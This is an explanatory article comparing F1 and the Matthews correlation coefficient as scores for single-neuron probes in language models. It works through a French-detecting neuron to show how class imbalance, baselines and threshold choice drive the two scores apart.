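# Matthews correlation and F1 as scores for single-neuron probes on imbalanced concepts in language models

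## How one neuron is scored as a detector of a concept

A single-neuron probe is a classifier that predicts, from the activation of one neuron in a language model, whether a text has some property, such as being in French. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, use such probes to find out whether individual neurons correspond to recognisable concepts. Testing a probe yields four counts, which record how often the neuron fired and did not fire on texts with the concept and on texts without it. To compare thousands of neurons, researchers reduce these counts to one number, usually the F1 score and sometimes the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). The two scores can give very different impressions of the same neuron. The neuron in the example below scores 0.92 on F1 and 0.52 on MCC. The difference has to do with imbalance, because far more of the texts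 have the concept than lack it.

### From an activation to a yes or no

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of numbers for each token, which the layers update one after another. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. If h is the vector that comes in, the MLP adds to it

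W₂ · σ(W₁ · γ(h) + b₁) + b₂

where γ normalises the vector, the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ are learned in training, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. In many models σ is GELU, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and squashes strongly negative ones to nearly zero.

A neuron is one entry of the output vector of σ, and its activation on a token is the value of that entry. The model computes this value by applying GELU to a weighted sum of the normalised input plus an offset. The smallest model in the open Pythia family has 12,288 neurons across six layers, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model has 524,288.

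Some researchers call any coordinate of any internal vector a neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word for the values just after the nonlinearity, because those coordinates are more likely to be individually meaningful. One could rotate the axes of the vector that passes from layer to layer and adjust the weights to match without much changing the model's behavior, so there is no special reason to expect a single coordinate of that vector to mean anything. The nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which removes this freedom. This makes a single neuron a more plausible place to look for a single concept, though it doesn't guarantee that one is there.

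An activation is a real number, but "in French" is a yes-or-no property, so the activation has to be converted into a yes-or-no prediction. Cao, Chicco and Hoffman (2020) describe the usual method in *The MCC-F1 curve*. A classifier gives every example a score and predicts positive when the score exceeds a threshold. In a single-neuron probe, the score is the neuron's activation, and the neuron counts as firing when its activation exceeds the firing threshold.

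For the French example, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing, which restricts a probe to a handful of neurons or, in the limit, just one. They took their texts from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings labelled by language. Many documents were too long for the set-up, so they cut a random stretch from each, partly to avoid opening passages that might reveal the speaker's country. This left 28,084 sequences of up to 512 tokens in nine languages. On average, about 11 percent of the sequences were positives for any one language.

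An experimenter can score a neuron token by token for a concept such as "noun", which labels a single token. For "French", which labels a whole passage, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens of a sequence. But a neuron that fires only on French nouns also has a raised average on French text, so the averages alone can't distinguish it from a neuron that fires on French in general. To rule out such narrower neurons, they checked the activations on individual tokens for the neurons that looked most promising.

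Next comes the cut. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns an activation a into a probability

1 / (1 + e^−(wa + b))

and learns the weight w and the offset b from the training texts. The probability passes one half exactly where wa + b passes zero. For a positive w, then, the regression amounts to a single firing threshold at a = −b/w. With w = 6 and b = −1.8, to take invented values, the neuron counts as firing on every text where its average activation exceeds 0.3. (A negative w would mean that low activation goes with the concept, and the rule would run the other way.) A researcher could also skip the regression, try many cuts on the training texts and keep whichever does best.

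The counts come from held-out texts, which were not used in any earlier step. Among 12,288 neurons, a few will match the French labels in the training texts partly by luck. A search for the best neuron will tend to pick these, but the luck won't carry over to new texts.

### The four counts

Suppose that the held-out set has 1,000 texts, that 800 of them are in French, and that the neuron fires on 760 of these and on 100 of the other 200. The numbers are made up, and French is far more common here than in the Europarl data. The table of outcomes, or confusion matrix, looks like this:

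| | Neuron fires | Neuron stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Text is in French | 760 true positives (TP) | 40 false negatives (FN) |
| Text is not in French | 100 false positives (FP) | 100 true negatives (TN) |

Precision is the share of firings that are right:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 760/860 = 0.88

Recall is the share of French texts on which the neuron fires:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 760/800 = 0.95

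Precision and recall together carry information that any single score loses. Gurnee and colleagues read high recall with low precision as a hint that the neuron represents something broader than the labelled concept, or several unrelated things. They read high precision with low recall as a hint that it represents something narrower, such as French nouns. The neuron in the table scores well on both.

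### F1 and intersection-over-union

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In terms of the counts,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and for the French neuron this gives 1,520/1,660, or 0.92. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A neuron with perfect precision that catches only a tenth of the French texts gets an F1 of 0.18, where the ordinary average would be 0.55.

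F1 comes from information retrieval, where C. J. van Rijsbergen used it in the 1970s to grade search systems. But *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) traces the same harmonic mean back to two ecological papers of the 1940s, one by Dice and one by Sørensen. The formula leaves out true negatives. This is sensible for a search engine, because almost every document in a large collection is irrelevant to a given query and stays unretrieved, so a score that gave credit for all of them would be high for nearly any system. It is less clear that this is sensible for a neuron, since a neuron that does not activate on German does part of what a French detector should do.

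The equal weight on precision and recall is also a choice. Van Rijsbergen's general formula has a parameter α that sets the balance,

F = 1 / (α/precision + (1 − α)/recall)

and F1 is the case α = 1/2. *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* (2014) warns that the general measure can be overly sensitive to small changes in α. For the French neuron it hardly matters, because any α from 0 to 1 gives a value between 0.88 and 0.95.

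Some work on neurons uses intersection-over-union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, in place of F1. It takes the texts on which the neuron fires and the texts that have the concept, and divides the size of the overlap by the size of the two sets together:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Dividing the top and bottom of the F1 formula by TP + FP + FN turns it into

F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU)

The French neuron has an IoU of 760/900 = 0.84, and the formula F1 = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU) gives 1.69/1.84 = 0.92, which matches its F1 score. Because F1 rises whenever IoU rises, the two measures rank any set of neurons in the same order. Both ignore true negatives. Their averages, however, can rank groups of neurons differently. Two neurons with IoU 0.5 each have a lower mean IoU than a pair with 0.1 and 0.95 (0.50 against 0.53), but a higher mean F1 (0.67 against 0.58). A comparison of whole layers or models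 by average score could therefore come out differently under the two measures.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

MCC uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The formula looks arbitrary until one sees that it is the ordinary Pearson correlation between two columns of zeros and ones. Write 1 in the first column for every text on which the neuron fires and 1 in the second for every text in French. The covariance of the two columns is the share of texts with a 1 in both, minus the share one would expect if firing and French had nothing to do with each other. In the example the neuron fires on 86 percent of all texts and 80 percent are French, so chance alone would put 0.86 × 0.80 = 0.688 of the texts in the overlap. The actual share is 0.760, and the covariance is the difference, 0.072. Pearson's formula then divides by the two standard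 deviations, √(0.86 × 0.14) = 0.347 for the neuron and √(0.80 × 0.20) = 0.4 for the labels, which gives 0.52. The formula with counts leads to the same place:

(760 · 100 − 100 · 40) / √(860 · 800 · 200 · 140) = 72,000/138,795 = 0.52

Put in texts, 688 of the 760 hits are what a neuron that fired this often would collect at random.

The biochemist Brian Matthews introduced the Matthews correlation coefficient in 1975 to compare predictions of a protein's secondary structure, such as which stretches of the chain coil into helices, with the structure found by X-ray crystallography. Statisticians had long known the same quantity as the phi coefficient, which Udny Yule described in 1912.

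MCC runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the neuron fires on exactly the texts with the concept, 0 when firing and concept are uncorrelated, and −1 when the neuron fires on exactly the texts without the concept. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and has no fixed value for uncorrelated firing, so equal MCC and F1 scores don't mean equal quality. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a classifier marks 60 of 100 positives and 50 of 100 negatives as positive. By the formulas above, its F1 is 0.57, which seems middling, and its MCC is 0.10. MCC is the better description here, because the classifier marks negatives as positive almost as often as it does positives.

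Chicco and Jurman point out that MCC also treats the two classes alike, while F1 doesn't. If we treat the French neuron's inactivity as a signal that a text is not in French, true positives swap with true negatives, and false positives with false negatives. F1 then drops from 0.92 to 0.59, and MCC stays at 0.52.

### Where 0.92 and 0.52 come from

Most of the gap between the two scores comes from the 100 false alarms in the table. There are only 200 texts in other languages, and the neuron fires on half of them, which is no better than chance. These false alarms add little to the denominator of F1, which counts the 760 hits twice.

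Changing that cell while leaving the French texts alone shows how little F1 depends on it here:

| False alarms among the 200 non-French texts | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.86 | −0.10 |

In the last row the neuron fires on every text that is not in French and misses 40 that are. Firing has become slightly less common on French than elsewhere, and so the correlation is negative. F1 is still 0.86, a value that in a list of results would look like a find. (A detector that fired on all 1,000 texts without exception would get 0.89.)

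The score of 0.92 is correct. The neuron fires on 95 percent of the French texts, and 88 percent of its firings are on French texts. But 80 percent of all the texts are French, and neither precision nor recall adjusts for that.

### When MCC is undefined

If a neuron fires on every held-out text, there are no true negatives or false negatives, so the numerator of MCC and one factor under the square root are both zero, and MCC becomes 0/0. The same happens when the neuron never fires. Such neurons occur in practice, for example when a threshold fitted on the training texts lies above every activation in a small test set.

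When a neuron gives the same output on every text, MCC is 0/0, and by convention it is set to 0. Chicco and Jurman justify this value by replacing the two empty cells with a small number ε and letting ε shrink to zero. The numerator shrinks in proportion to ε and the denominator only in proportion to √ε, so the quotient goes to zero. A score of 0 also makes sense because such a neuron carries no information about which texts are in French. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark that asks language models whether sentences in 30 languages contain errors, follows the convention for models that give every sentence the same answer. Cao and colleagues plot MCC against F1 over all thresholds but leave out the two end points.

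F1 needs no such fix in these cases. When computed directly from the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives, it is 0 for a neuron that never fires, even though precision is 0/0.

MCC is again 0/0 if the held-out set contains no French or only French. This time the cause is the data, and reporting a zero would wrongly suggest that someone had tested the neuron and found no relation. If the neuron also classifies every one of those texts correctly, Chicco and Jurman would set MCC to 1, which is hard to defend as a correlation. When the concept is rare and the test set is small, it is worth checking that the set includes texts with and without the concept before interpreting a score.

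### Another measure with the same abbreviation

In representation learning, the study of what the internal variables of a trained network encode, "MCC" often means "mean correlation coefficient". *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces its use as a metric to Hyvarinen and Morioka in 2016. To compute it, one correlates every learned variable with every true one, pairs them to maximize the sum of the absolute correlations, and averages those correlations over the pairs. It describes a whole set of variables and, unlike the Matthews correlation coefficient, doesn't require a threshold or a table of four counts.

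The Matthews correlation coefficient is easy to confuse with the mean correlation coefficient, which is also reported alongside F1. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders, networks that decompose a model's activations into a sparse sum of directions, on artificial data where the true directions are known. It reports "GT-MCC", the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions, which doesn't depend on firing. It also reports "GT-F1", which is F1 as defined above, computed from when a learned unit fires and when its matching true feature does.

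*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses a score closer to Matthews correlation. The score is the average correlation between binary concepts and the activations of the features that match them best. The activations are not binary, but if each were thresholded first, every term in the average would be a Matthews coefficient.

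## How class balance drives the two scores apart

The French neuron scored an F1 of 0.92 and an MCC of 0.52 on a set in which four out of five texts were French. In the Europarl data, the average language accounted for about one text in nine. If the neuron still fired on 95 percent of French texts and half of all others, but only 11 percent of the texts were French, its F1 would fall to 0.32 and its MCC to 0.28, entirely because of the changed mix of texts.

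### Both scores from three rates

Writing both scores in terms of recall, r, and two other rates separates the neuron's effect on them from the dataset's. Prevalence, π, is the share of examples in the probing set (the labelled examples used for scoring) that have the concept. The false positive rate, f, is the share of examples without the concept on which the neuron fires. Prevalence is a property of the dataset, while recall and the false positive rate describe the neuron at its current firing threshold, and moving the threshold changes both. The French neuron has π = 0.8, r = 0.95 and f = 0.5.

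Dividing the four counts by the number of examples turns the table of outcomes into a table of shares:

| | Neuron fires | Neuron stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Has the concept | πr | π(1 − r) |
| Lacks the concept | (1 − π)f | (1 − π)(1 − f) |

The left column adds up to the firing rate, the share of all examples on which the neuron fires:

q = πr + (1 − π)f

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The denominator is the sum of TP + FN, which is π, and TP + FP, which is q. So

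F1 = 2πr / (π + q)

For MCC, the covariance of firing and concept is πr − πq. Since r − q = r − πr − (1 − π)f = (1 − π)(r − f), the covariance equals π(1 − π)(r − f). The two standard deviations are √(π(1 − π)) and √(q(1 − q)), and dividing by them gives

MCC = (r − f) · √( π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)) )

For the French neuron, q is 0.86, F1 is 1.52/1.66 = 0.92 and MCC is 0.45 × 0.4/0.347 = 0.52, as before. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) reach an equivalent formula in *Mind your prevalence!*, a paper on classifiers that predict the biological activity of chemicals. They write it in terms of sensitivity (recall) and specificity (1 − f).

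The factor r − f, known as Youden's index or informedness, doesn't depend on prevalence. The square root does, and it can raise or lower MCC: it is 1.15 for the French neuron and would be well below 1 for a good detector of a very rare concept. In F1, the false positive rate appears only inside q, where it is multiplied by 1 − π. When the concept is common, 1 − π is small, so false positives lower F1 only a little. With r fixed at 0.95, raising f from 0 to 1 lowers F1 from 0.97 to 0.86 at π = 0.8, but from 0.97 to 0.32 at π = 0.2.

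The two scores also differ in how much a single error lowers them. If the French neuron missed 40 more French texts, its F1 would be 0.889 and its MCC 0.42. If it instead fired on 40 more texts in other languages, its F1 would be 0.894 and its MCC 0.33. The false alarms lower MCC more because 40 texts are a fifth of the non-French texts but only a twentieth of the French ones. Lavazza and Morasca (2022), in *Comparing φ and the F-measure as performance metrics for software-related classifications*, call MCC perfectly symmetrical between misses and false alarms. That is true of the formula when hits and true negatives stay fixed, but in a given dataset each new miss removes a hit and each new false alarm removes a true negative.

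### The always-fire baseline

A detector that fires on every example has r = f = q = 1, and its F1 is

2π / (1 + π)

Cao and colleagues derive the same value from counts, as 2P/(2P + N) for P positives and N negatives. It is 0.95 at a prevalence of 0.9, 0.67 at 0.5, 0.33 at 0.2 and 0.02 at 0.01.

Firing on everything is one way to carry no information about a concept, and there are others. A neuron that fires on a random tenth of all texts has r = f = q = 0.1. For any neuron unrelated to the concept, recall and the false positive rate both equal the firing rate apart from sampling noise, and the formula reduces to

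F1 ≈ 2πq / (π + q)

which is the harmonic mean of the prevalence and the firing rate. It grows with q, so always firing gives the highest F1 that is possible on average without information. Other authors have used lower baselines. Lavazza and Morasca compare against a guesser that says "yes" at rate π, which gets an F1 of π, and Chicco and Jurman consider a coin toss, where q is one half.

| Prevalence | F1, fires on a random 10% | F1, coin toss | F1, fires at rate π | F1, always fires |
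|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the top row, F1 ranges from 0.18 to 0.95, although none of the four detectors is related to the concept. If a researcher ranked thousands of neurons by F1 on a concept this common, neurons that fire on nearly everything would take many of the top places. For a rare concept the problem almost disappears, since every unrelated detector scores close to zero.

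MCC for an unrelated neuron is about 0 at every prevalence and firing rate, because r − f is about 0, but it varies around 0 in a finite sample. Lavazza and Morasca note that MCC² times the number of examples n is the chi-squared statistic of the table, so a typical chance value is around 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 texts. The highest chance value is larger when many neurons are searched. Among 12,288 independent neurons unrelated to French, the best would reach an MCC of roughly 0.12 on 1,000 texts.

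A neuron that does carry information can still score below the always-fire baseline on F1. Comparing the two formulas shows that this happens when

1 − r > (1 − π)(1 − f)

that is, when the share of positives that the neuron misses is larger than the share of all examples that are true negatives. At π = 0.9 true negatives make up at most a tenth of the set. Any neuron that misses more than a tenth of the positives will therefore lose to a detector that always fires, even if it never gives a false alarm. With r = 0.89 and f = 0, for example, F1 is 0.94 against a baseline of 0.95. The MCC of that neuron is 0.67.

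### One neuron at five prevalences

The next table keeps one neuron fixed, with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and changes only the dataset.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Always-fire F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

F1 falls with each row down the table because, as positives get rarer, a larger share of the firings are false alarms. In the top row, where F1 is highest, it is slightly below the baseline.

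MCC is highest at middle prevalence values and falls as the concept becomes rarer or more common. At a prevalence of 0.1, half of the neuron's firings are wrong. At 0.9, nearly all its firings are right, but half its silences are wrong. Out of 1,000 texts, it stays silent on 90 that have the concept and 90 that lack it. F1 doesn't reflect this because it ignores how often the neuron is correctly silent.

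Guesné and colleagues describe the curve of MCC against prevalence as umbrella-shaped. It drops to zero at both ends, except for neurons whose recall or false positive rate is exactly 0 or 1. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* plots several such curves, which are more symmetric when recall and specificity are similar. The top of the umbrella has a simple form. Rewriting the formula for MCC in terms of the odds π/(1 − π) and setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

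π/(1 − π) = √( f(1 − f) / (r(1 − r)) )

where MCC reaches √(r(1 − f)) − √(f(1 − r)). For the neuron in the table the peak is 0.80, at a prevalence of one half.

With r = 0.95 and f = 0.5, the French neuron's MCC of 0.52 is close to the highest possible, 0.53, which occurs at a prevalence of 0.70. On a balanced set, its MCC would be 0.50 and its F1 0.78. The imbalance in the original example therefore changed MCC little but raised F1 by 0.14, about a third of the gap between the F1 of 0.92 and the MCC of 0.52. Most of the gap would remain on a balanced set, where a detector that always fires gets an F1 of 0.67.

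The neuron with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1 has an MCC of 0.62 at π = 0.9, well below the 0.80 it would get on a balanced set. A modest MCC on a common concept can thus come from a neuron that separates the classes poorly or from a good one tested on few negatives. Reporting r and f alongside the MCC would distinguish the two cases.

Comparisons across datasets have the same weakness. Guesné and colleagues give a made-up example in which a classifier has a recall of 0.68 and a specificity of 0.85 on a set with 60 percent positives. The modeller then discards the compounds outside the range for which the model was built. On the remaining half, recall rises to 0.71 and specificity to 0.89, but positives now make up 90 percent, and MCC falls from 0.52 to 0.38. By the formula above, F1 correctly rises, from 0.76 to 0.82, but the higher prevalence would have raised it even if the classifier had not improved.

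Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, count this dependence on prevalence among the disadvantages of MCC, since it gets in the way of comparisons across datasets. The remedy that Guesné and colleagues recommend is to calculate every MCC as though the set were balanced. Setting π to one half gives

balanced MCC = (r − f) / √(1 − (r + f − 1)²)

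and in their example this rises from 0.54 to 0.61. One could do the same with F1, which at π = 0.5 becomes 2r/(1 + r + f). The adjustment assumes that r and f would stay the same in a set with a different mix. For a neuron that is doubtful if the new negatives are of another kind, such as Italian instead of German for a detector of French.

### Why high F1 with modest MCC needs a common concept

F1 and prevalence together do not fix MCC, because the firing rate can still vary. Lavazza and Morasca eliminate recall from the two formulas and get

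MCC = ( (π + q) · F1 − 2πq ) / ( 2 · √(π(1 − π)q(1 − q)) )

They then look for the smallest and largest values of this expression over all firing rates that are possible for the given F1 and π. The largest is

√( (1 − π) · F1 / (2 − (1 + π) · F1) )

and the smallest, as long as F1 is at or above the always-fire baseline, is

√( F1 · ((1 + π) · F1 − 2π) / (1 − π) )

The smallest MCC possible at a given F1 is zero exactly when F1 equals the always-fire baseline, 2π/(1 + π). An F1 above this baseline therefore guarantees a positive MCC. Below it, a different formula gives the smallest MCC, which is negative, so the neuron may fire less often on the concept than elsewhere.

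For an F1 of 0.9 the limits are as follows:

| Prevalence | Lowest possible MCC | Highest possible MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When at most half of the examples have the concept, an F1 of 0.9 rules out a weak Matthews correlation. When 90% of the examples have it, the same F1 is compatible with a Matthews correlation anywhere from slightly negative to fairly strong.

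One can also solve for prevalence. A neuron with a given F1 and a non-negative MCC can exist only if

π ≥ (F1² − MCC²) / (F1 · (2 − F1) − MCC²)

With the French neuron's unrounded scores, the right-hand side is 0.79, so French must make up at least 79% of any set that produces both scores. An F1 of 0.8 with an MCC of 0.3 requires a prevalence of at least 0.63. This bound is useful when a publication reports both scores but not the class balance, because an F1 far above the MCC is by itself evidence that the positives were in the majority.

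### Rare concepts and true negatives

Most concepts one might look for in a language model are rare in ordinary text. Crall (2023) works out how MCC behaves in that case in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*. The problem came from object detection, where a program draws boxes around the objects in a picture, and there is no natural limit to the number of boxes it correctly leaves out. A large text corpus similarly has an almost endless supply of tokens that lack any given concept.

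The proof keeps TP, FP and FN fixed and lets TN grow. Dividing the top and bottom of the MCC formula by TN gives

MCC = (TP − FP · FN/TN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(1 + FP/TN)(1 + FN/TN) )

Each of the three terms with TN underneath goes to zero, which leaves

TP / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN) ) = √(precision × recall)

This limit is the geometric mean of precision and recall, also called the Fowlkes–Mallows index. Crall confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Lean, and found while revising the paper that ecologists already knew it. Svante Janson and Jan Vegelius had pointed it out for the phi coefficient in 1981, without writing out a proof.

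The French neuron makes a convenient example. Keep its 760 hits, 40 misses and 100 false alarms, and add texts in other languages on which it stays silent:

| True negatives | Prevalence | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| no limit | → 0 | 0.92 | → 0.92 |

When the concept is rare, true negatives have little effect on MCC, so the common objection that F1 leaves them out nearly applies to MCC too. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 true negatives adds only 0.003 to MCC.

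Janson and Vegelius thought that a measure of how often two species occur together should ignore sites where neither occurs. Two meadow flowers shouldn't score as more closely associated because someone added sites in swamps and cities, where neither grows. The same argument applies to neurons. A researcher could raise the French neuron's MCC from 0.52 to 0.85, without changing F1, by adding 900 texts that are easy to reject, such as Greek ones. Whether the higher score is deserved depends on whether a French detector should be tested on rejecting Greek. It probably should, but rejecting Italian is a much harder test.

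In Crall's limit, the number of false alarms stays fixed as negatives are added. In the five-row table, the false positive rate stayed fixed instead, so false alarms multiplied along with the negatives, precision collapsed, and MCC fell to 0.26 in the bottom row. A neuron that fires on a tenth of all texts scores poorly on both measures for a concept found in one text in a hundred. If r and f stay fixed while π shrinks, F1 falls roughly in proportion to π and MCC in proportion to √π. For the neuron with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, reducing prevalence from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers F1 from 0.15 to 0.02 and MCC from 0.26 to 0.08.

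As the concept becomes rarer, MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is never higher than the geometric mean, so in this limit MCC is at least as high as F1. The two scores are equal when precision equals recall. For a given F1, the gap is largest when either precision or recall is 1, and MCC is then the square root of intersection-over-union. At an F1 of 0.5, MCC can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.58.

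At any actual prevalence MCC can still be the lower of the two. For a neuron with equal precision and recall it always is, because Lavazza and Morasca's formulas then reduce to

MCC = (F1 − π) / (1 − π)

which is below F1 for every π above zero. In the five-row table, MCC is behind F1 at a prevalence of 0.1 (0.62 against 0.64) and ahead at 0.01. The two scores meet at a prevalence of around 0.075.

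### Swapping the concept for its complement

In many probing tasks, the choice of which label counts as the concept is close to arbitrary. A researcher who studies tense could treat either past-tense or present-tense verbs as the positives. If the researcher swaps the labels and also counts the neuron not firing as a positive prediction, π becomes 1 − π, r becomes 1 − f, f becomes 1 − r and q becomes 1 − q.

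MCC doesn't change. The factor r − f becomes (1 − f) − (1 − r), which is r − f again, and the products π(1 − π) and q(1 − q) are the same as before. F1 becomes

2(1 − π)(1 − f) / (2 − π − q)

For the French neuron this gives 0.20/0.34 = 0.59, the same value as from the counts, against 0.92 before the swap.

Swapping also explains why the neuron with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1 had the same MCC at prevalences of 0.9 and 0.1. The two rows of the table describe the same predictions with the positive and negative classes swapped. If 90 percent of a corpus is in English and a neuron detects English with these rates, its F1 is 0.94. Using the same neuron's inactivity to detect the texts that are not in English gives an F1 of 0.64.

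If the labels are swapped but firing still counts as "yes", MCC changes sign. As a detector of "not French", the French neuron has 100 hits, 760 false alarms and 100 misses, for an F1 of 0.19 and an MCC of −0.52. The neuron looks useless by F1, but the large negative MCC suggests that its silence might be a decent signal, as with a neuron that the concept switches off.

Chicco and Jurman mention that F1 can be repaired by computing it for both labels and taking the average. For the French neuron this gives 0.75, whichever label is treated as the concept. They add that this averaging is biased and far from standard practice. Averaging would also remove the focus on positives, which is the main reason for using F1.

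### When the scores rank neurons differently

Researchers often search for the neuron that best matches a concept, and in that search the ranking of neurons matters more than their exact scores. For example, a balanced set might contain 1,000 texts, 500 of them in French. A broad neuron fires on 475 of the French texts and 300 of the others, so r = 0.95 and f = 0.6. A narrow neuron fires on 300 of the French texts and 25 of the others, so r = 0.6 and f = 0.05. The broad neuron has a higher F1 than the narrow one (0.75 versus 0.73) but a lower MCC (0.42 versus 0.59).

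The broad neuron might respond to Romance languages in general, and the narrow one to parliamentary formulas that occur in only some French speeches. A search by F1 would return the broad neuron, although its F1 is only 0.08 higher than that of a neuron that always fires, and it makes 325 errors compared with the narrow neuron's 225. A search by MCC would return the narrow neuron, which is right 92 percent of the time when it fires. Calling either one the model's French neuron would be a mistake, but when the narrow one fires, that is at least good evidence that the text is French.

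It would be tempting to conclude that MCC favors narrow neurons, but the ranking depends on prevalence under both scores:

| Prevalence | F1, broad | F1, narrow | MCC, broad | MCC, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The broad neuron has the higher F1 when more than 47 percent of the texts are French. It has the higher MCC only above 82 percent, where so few negatives remain that its many false alarms weigh less than the narrow neuron's many misses. Between 47 and 82 percent, the two scores therefore rank the neurons differently. Below that range the narrow neuron is better on both scores, and above it the broad neuron is. Using a probing set with a larger share of French than real text could therefore change which neuron ranks best on either score.

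The two scores disagree for a different reason when the concept is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts have the concept. One neuron fires on 30 of those 100 texts and on no others, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.3. A second neuron fires on 50 of them and on 50 texts without the concept, so its precision and recall are both 0.5. The second neuron has the higher F1, 0.50 to 0.46, but the first has the higher MCC, 0.55 to 0.50, using the rare-concept limit.

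The scores differ because the harmonic mean, used in F1, penalizes a gap between precision and recall more than the geometric mean, which MCC approaches when the concept is rare. True negatives contribute very little to the difference. A broad neuron that catches all 100 positives with a precision of 0.3 has an F1 of 0.46 and a limiting MCC of 0.55, the same as a narrow neuron with perfect precision and a recall of 0.3. For a rare concept, MCC is therefore more lenient than F1 toward one-sided neurons, and it moves up the list both those that capture a clean fragment of the concept and those that capture the whole concept along with a lot of unrelated material.

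As the concept becomes more common, the MCCs of the narrow and broad versions diverge. At a prevalence of 0.1, the neuron with precision 1 and recall 0.3 has an MCC of 0.53, and the one with precision 0.3 and recall 1 has an MCC of 0.47. F1 is still 0.46 for both.

Lavazza and Morasca calculate how much higher one neuron's F1 must be than another's to guarantee that its MCC is also higher. If one neuron has an F1 of 0.6, a second neuron on the same dataset needs an F1 above 0.66 when the prevalence is 0.05, and above 0.78 when it is 0.5. At a prevalence of 0.8, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.90. For common concepts, a difference of a few hundredths in F1 is therefore weak evidence of which neuron has the higher MCC.

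Reversals are frequent in research on predicting faulty software modules. Yao (2020), in *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance*, collected eight studies that report both scores. Among 4,017 pairwise comparisons, 23 percent changed direction when MCC replaced F1. Lavazza and Morasca recomputed MCC for a study of four methods on six software projects, where 25 to 63 percent of the modules were faulty. CoForest had the best F1 on five of the projects, but a simple naive Bayes classifier had the best MCC on all six. On three of the five projects where CoForest had the best F1, its score was lower than that of a detector that flags every module.

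## How the choice of threshold changes each score

Most of the comparisons above held recall (r) and the false positive rate (f) fixed. Lowering the firing threshold raises both, because the neuron fires on more texts with the concept and more texts without it. Anyone who reports a single F1 and MCC for a neuron has therefore chosen a threshold, often by keeping the default.

### A simulated neuron

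Suppose a neuron's activation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for texts without the concept and on 2 for texts with it. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, a threshold t gives

r = Φ(2 − t) and f = Φ(−t)

and the formulas for F1 and MCC do the rest.

| Threshold | r | f | F1, π = 0.9 | MCC, π = 0.9 | F1, π = 0.1 | MCC, π = 0.1 |
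|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| −1 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

At a prevalence of 0.9, lowering the threshold from 0 to −1 barely changes F1 (0.96 to 0.95), while MCC drops from 0.56 to 0.36. In a set of 1,000 texts, 900 of which have the concept, the lower threshold raises the hits from 880 to 899 and the false alarms from 50 to 84. The 34 extra false alarms have little effect on F1 because there are almost 900 hits, and lowering the threshold further can't take F1 below 0.947, the baseline for a neuron that always fires. MCC drops much more because the neuron now stays silent on only 16 of the 100 texts without the concept, down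 from 50.

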